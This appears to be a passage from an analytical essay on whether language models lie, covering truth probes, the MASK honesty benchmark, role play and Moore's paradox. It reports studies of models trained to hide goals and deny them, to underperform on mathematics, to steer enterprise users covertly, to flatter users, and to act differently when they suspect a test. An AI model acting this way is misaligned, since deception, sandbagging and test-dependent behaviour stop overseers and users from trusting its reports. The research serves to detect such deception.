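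The probe may also have been applied to the wrong part of the conversation. The researchers put each statement in the user's turn, and Beckmann and Butlin found signs that Qwen 3 32B's own character is not active while the model reads what a user has written. However, the results didn't change much when Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the model's turn instead.

Beckmann and Butlin cite contrary evidence from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which they say found that the truth direction depends on the character the model is playing. If that were generally so, a probe should score the aether claim as true while the model plays Darwin, and the gap between feature and output would disappear. In the experiment with historical characters, the gap mostly remained. It isn't clear why the two studies differ.

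### Aristotle and the default assistant

Sturgeon and colleagues introduce their question with a model that plays Aristotle and denies that the Earth orbits the Sun (Aristotle was not among the 15 characters they tested). If a feature in the network marks this denial as false, the example fits the test case. It is still no sign of deceit or indifference, because the character is saying what he believes. The output also depends on what Aristotle actually thought, and a model that had him place the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits would be playing him badly.

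The network may even represent what a character such as Darwin would say separately from what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish the falsehoods a character would accept from those the character would reject. It was right 95% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. However, the probe might only have learned to recognise obsolete theories.

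The default assistant is a harder case. We know from Aristotle's writings what he believed about the Sun, but we have no independent record of what the assistant believes. Developers train it to be knowledgeable and accurate, so it is natural to assume that the character believes whatever the network represents as true. Users also rely on its answers as information, whereas someone who has asked to talk to Aristotle expects ancient astronomy. When the assistant asserts something that a feature marks as false, we can't explain this just as role-playing.

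Marks and colleagues discuss a similar problem in fiction. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake, may not know any better, or may be using the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message to readers. A truth-tracking feature makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the assistant's false answer. If the mistake is intended, the network might be portraying an assistant who has sincerely accepted the user's myth, or one who knows better and wants to please the user. Only in the second case would the assistant be saying something it disbelieves.

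We can't tell from a single answer whether the network is portraying a misinformed assistant or a flatterer. Follow-up questions, like the one about what an astronaut could photograph from the Moon, could help, and so might internal evidence. Beckmann and Butlin describe research that found a direction in the network for sycophancy, which researchers can use to predict and control it. If this direction were strongly active during the false answer, that would be some evidence that the network was portraying a flatterer.

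Some false answers don't seem to express any character's beliefs. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network portrays the assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who says no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. Qwen3-0.6B's habit of answering YES may be similar.

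Marks and colleagues also don't think the present evidence settles whether the network has aims of its own. It could be an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own reasons, in which case the assistant could be sincere while the network used it to deceive. Or it could be more like an operating system that runs the character without wanting anything.

One of their experiments suggests that training can make the network and the assistant harder to distinguish. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether to ask for help with a harmless probability problem or with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the coin landing on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the network from before assistant training usually gave the two results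 about equal chances. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice.

Beckmann and Butlin point out that developers are trying to make the helpful assistant the only stable character a network can adopt. If they succeeded, each network would have one mind, at least if a character is a single believer across all its conversations. Outside deliberate role play, a conflict between the truth-tracking feature and the assistant's answer could then no longer be a disagreement between an author and a character.

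## When a model can be called honest or a liar

To lie, a single subject must both assert something and believe it is false. Suppose an engineer believes that a product is unsafe, while a press officer who has never heard of the problem announces that it is safe. The engineer hasn't asserted anything and the press officer believes her own announcement, so neither has lied. Honesty also requires the assertion and the belief to belong to the same subject.

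A truth-tracking feature is therefore neither honest nor dishonest, because it doesn't assert anything. The test case can be a lie only if the same subject holds the belief and makes the assertion. That subject might be the network or the assistant character. But if only the network holds the belief, a character it plays, such as Aristotle, doesn't lie by contradicting it.

### Who makes the assertion

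A group can assert something together, as when demonstrators chant a slogan, or through a spokesperson. A model's output looks more like a spokesperson's statement, because asserting something together requires each member to intend the message, and an attention head has no such intention.

On Lackey's account, a spokesperson must intend to convey some information and have the authority to convey it for the group. This is too broad because it also covers what a statement merely implies. A letting agency might truthfully advertise that a house has a new roof, hoping tenants won't ask about the cellar, which floods. That is misleading, but most philosophers wouldn't call it a lie. On a stricter account, spokespeople assert something for a group only if they state it explicitly, present it as true and commit the group to it with the group's authority. A committed group owes reasons to anyone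 who challenges the claim, and people can blame it if the claim is false.

Explicit statements are easy to find in a chatbot's answer, but it is harder to say who is committed to them. The model's features can't owe anyone reasons or authorise a readout as a statement on their behalf. The assistant character can give reasons when a user objects, or retract the claim, but blaming it has little effect once the conversation is over. A company that deploys the chatbot can be committed in the full sense. If an airline uses a chatbot to explain its refund rules, customers can reasonably hold the airline to the answers.

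However, the airline usually doesn't know the model's internal states. If a feature marks an answer about refunds as false, the airline is asserting something that the model, but not the airline, may believe is false. The airline isn't lying in that case, although it may well be negligent. Researchers who measure honesty generally avoid this problem by treating the model as the speaker.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

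The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Ren and colleagues treat the second answer as the model's belief. Accuracy is then a match between the belief and the facts, and honesty is a match between the statement and the belief. One of their examples is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so there are four possibilities:

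| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | yes | yes |
| above 5% | not above 5% | yes | no |
| not above 5% | not above 5% | no | yes |
| not above 5% | above 5% | no | no |

In the last row, the model tries to say something false but accidentally says something true. A test that checked only whether the statement was true would give the model a perfect score.

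The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private so that developers can't train on them. People wrote the pressure prompts, which might ask a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to stand by a false claim it has already made. To find out what the model believed, the researchers asked it the question neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no questions, added two related ones. If the answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter and so couldn't lie about it. Another language model extracted the claim from each response. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4% of them.

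Among the ten models with listed rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its answers afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This suggests that the model could recognise the contradiction later, but it may have done so by rereading its answer, so the result is weak evidence of what it registered at the time.

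The usual honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it. A model that lies in 30 cases out of 100, evades in 30 and tells the truth in 40 scores 70%. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on the private examples, scores range from about 42% to 96%, and evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If that range applies to the top models too, a model that scores 96% plainly told the truth in only 61% to 71% of cases.

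Recent models often score well. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Progress isn't steady, though. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed certain instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

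The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK scores of about 45% for most of the models it tested and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It describes MASK as comparing a model's statements with its knowledge instead of its belief. Knowledge assumes more than belief because it has to be true, so this description leaves no room for a model that sincerely repeats a mistake, as in the third row of the table.

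Like the Bullshit Index, MASK compares two outputs and doesn't examine internal states.

### Identical denials

Probes can add evidence that the text doesn't contain. *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, aims to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. (As in the last row of the table, such a statement may happen to be true.) The researchers attribute a belief to a model if any one of these conditions holds:

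- The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim.
- The model asserts the claim once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it, changing as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in training without taking in the claim.

They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations in which the text itself showed whether the model was contradicting an established fact. They then tested the probes on models that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations on questions about AI safety, and to deny having it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the text distinguished the true denials from the false ones, but a probe on the models' internal states separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

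So a model's internal state while it denies a goal can depend on whether it has that goal. The probe was trained on ordinary facts, so it is less likely that it only recognised a rehearsed denial. The signal may also have been available in the output. When the researchers asked models whether they had answered truthfully, the logits for admitting or denying a lie separated true denials from false ones about as well as the probe did. Across eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for the logits and 0.908 for the probe.

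The most interesting result for the same-subject requirement comes from a model that behaved differently with enterprise customers and free users. When the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With free users, training had kept it close to the original model. The probe, set at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the character free users meet "believes" it has no hidden goal.

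If beliefs belong to characters, the denial to a free user is honest. If they belong to the network, which contains the goal in both cases, the denial is at least false. But it might not be a lie, because the network may have no access to the goal while talking to a free user.

The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The researchers think this model may not believe it has the goal of doing badly when they ask about it, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it needs separate evidence of the kind they looked for, because if they treated every lie the probe missed as a case where the model lacked the belief, no result could show that the probe was wrong.

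### Changed beliefs, role play and reflexes

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One reason is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and his colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A test that compared Gemini's answer under the first prompt with its belief about its identity without the prompt would label the answer a lie, even though it may have been a sincere mistake.

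MASK is meant to avoid this by leaving out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. The second condition in *Telling FIBS* depends on the same assumption that the belief a model shows without pressure remains when the pressure returns.

Role play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one MASK prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts this as a lie, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and his co-authors later told models that they could stop role-playing, the models almost always returned to their usual identity. Gemini also frequently guessed that the person behind a MASK prompt was an AI safety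 researcher, but rarely guessed this about prompts from real applications. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to speak as historical characters also quickly gave up the characters' false opinions.

Some developers now use tests that don't count obvious role play as lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a version of MASK graded this way, and gives dishonesty rates of 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9% on MASK, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The models differ, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the change in grading.

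The allowance is reasonable when everyone knows that the conversation is fiction. It is risky if a model mistakes a real situation for a story or a test, because the user would still be deceived. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures from one audit, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of transcripts. The audit didn't use MASK prompts, but a model that often suspects a test could plausibly mistake a conversation with a real user for one.

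The remaining problem is to distinguish an attempt to deceive from a learned response. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, a learned response is the better explanation. Researchers can similarly vary what a model's listener seems to know and see whether the model's false statements change. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

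Not every definition of lying requires an intent to deceive. A defendant who denies on the record something that everyone in court has seen on film seems to be lying, although he expects to fool nobody. MASK's definition includes the intent, but its designers built it into the scenarios and didn't check for it in the responses. Smith and his co-authors told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help the user build a biological weapon, and that it should reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The model may have known the letter was wrong, but it was hardly trying to deceive the user, since it immediately gave itself away. Whether it lied can therefore depend on whether the definition requires an intent to deceive.

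Showing that a model knowingly said something false doesn't require proof that it intended to deceive, but we still have to establish what it believed. A model can give a false answer by reflex without representing it as false, and a prompt or a role can change what it takes to be true.

### Moore's paradox

Honest speakers also need some grasp, if only in practice, of how assertion relates to belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief.

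Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, all spoken by an imaginary person called Robin. Like people, the models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions. Such a sentence stops being odd if Robin is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, because she hasn't vouched for what she read. When the models reasoned before answering, adding this context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

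The researchers then asked whether the models reached these judgments by thinking about the speaker. They had each model judge what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in when she said a given sentence. A listener who reasons about speakers should give matching answers to the two questions. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models judged that she would call it unsafe and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". But when given that sentence, many of them judged that she could well be in this situation.

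Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and apply a remembered rule. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they tested only one form of the paradox, in English.

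This reveals little about the models' own honesty, because every question was about Robin. A liar can explain why people should say only what they believe, and a small child can be honest without being able to explain it. Avoiding Moore's sentences would not make a model honest either, because a model that produces one outputs both halves, whereas in the test case it outputs only the false assertion and the contrary signal stays inside. The study does give a reason not to treat a model's fluent account of sincerity as evidence that it holds itself to that standard. It does not settle whether models make assertions at all, which philosophers still dispute.

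### Lying in the three variants

In variant (a), the feature has no effect on the answer, so it gives us no reason to call the model a liar. The model might be sincerely wrong or indifferent to the truth. Even if the feature guides other behaviour, and so amounts to a belief, a false answer it didn't influence looks more like a slip of the tongue than a lie, as when someone who knows the way says "left" instead of "right".

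Similarly, MASK gives an honesty score of 100% to a model that answers YES to every question. The model gives the same answer with and without pressure, so it never contradicts the belief MASK attributes to it. If its answers to related questions are inconsistent, MASK records that it has no belief, which also doesn't count as lying.

Variant (b) is the disputed case, and the answer depends on why the other influences outweigh the feature. A model that agrees with a user's myth because it treats the user's opinion as evidence may have changed its mind, like a person who trusts a friend over a vague memory. If it agrees because users like agreement, it is closer to a guest who praises a bad meal, which most people would call a kind lie.

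Whether a model is lying also depends on its overall confidence in the claim. Someone who flatly states a claim they think is probably false is lying, even if they aren't sure. A sensible requirement is that the speaker finds the claim more likely false than true. A single feature is not enough to establish whether a model meets this requirement, just as it is not enough to establish what the model believes.

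An experiment in *Telling FIBS* comes close to testing this variant. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an answer key that made it switch. For each question, they compared responses in which it switched with responses in which it didn't. After each response, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. In all but the smallest models, their best probes separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly.

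The models therefore seem to register that the hint changed their answers. But a student who defers to an answer key also knows that it changed her answer, and she isn't lying if she trusts the key. To show that the models were lying, researchers would need evidence that they still took their original answers to be true.

Variant (c) is the best candidate for a lie, because the model uses the truth to decide what to deny. The model that hid a user's gender still used it to choose French adjectives, so it is hard to argue that the information was unused or that the model's belief had changed. The denial could still be automatic, since the researchers had trained the model to give it. The case would be stronger if reversing the feature made the model deny the opposite, and if the denials stopped once the user clearly knew the truth.

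Sometimes the liar in variant (c) is easier to identify. If a company knows its product is unsafe and instructs its chatbot to tell customers it is safe, the company holds the belief and is committed to the assertion, like the tobacco company in Lackey's argument. The company is lying to its customers whether or not the chatbot believes anything.
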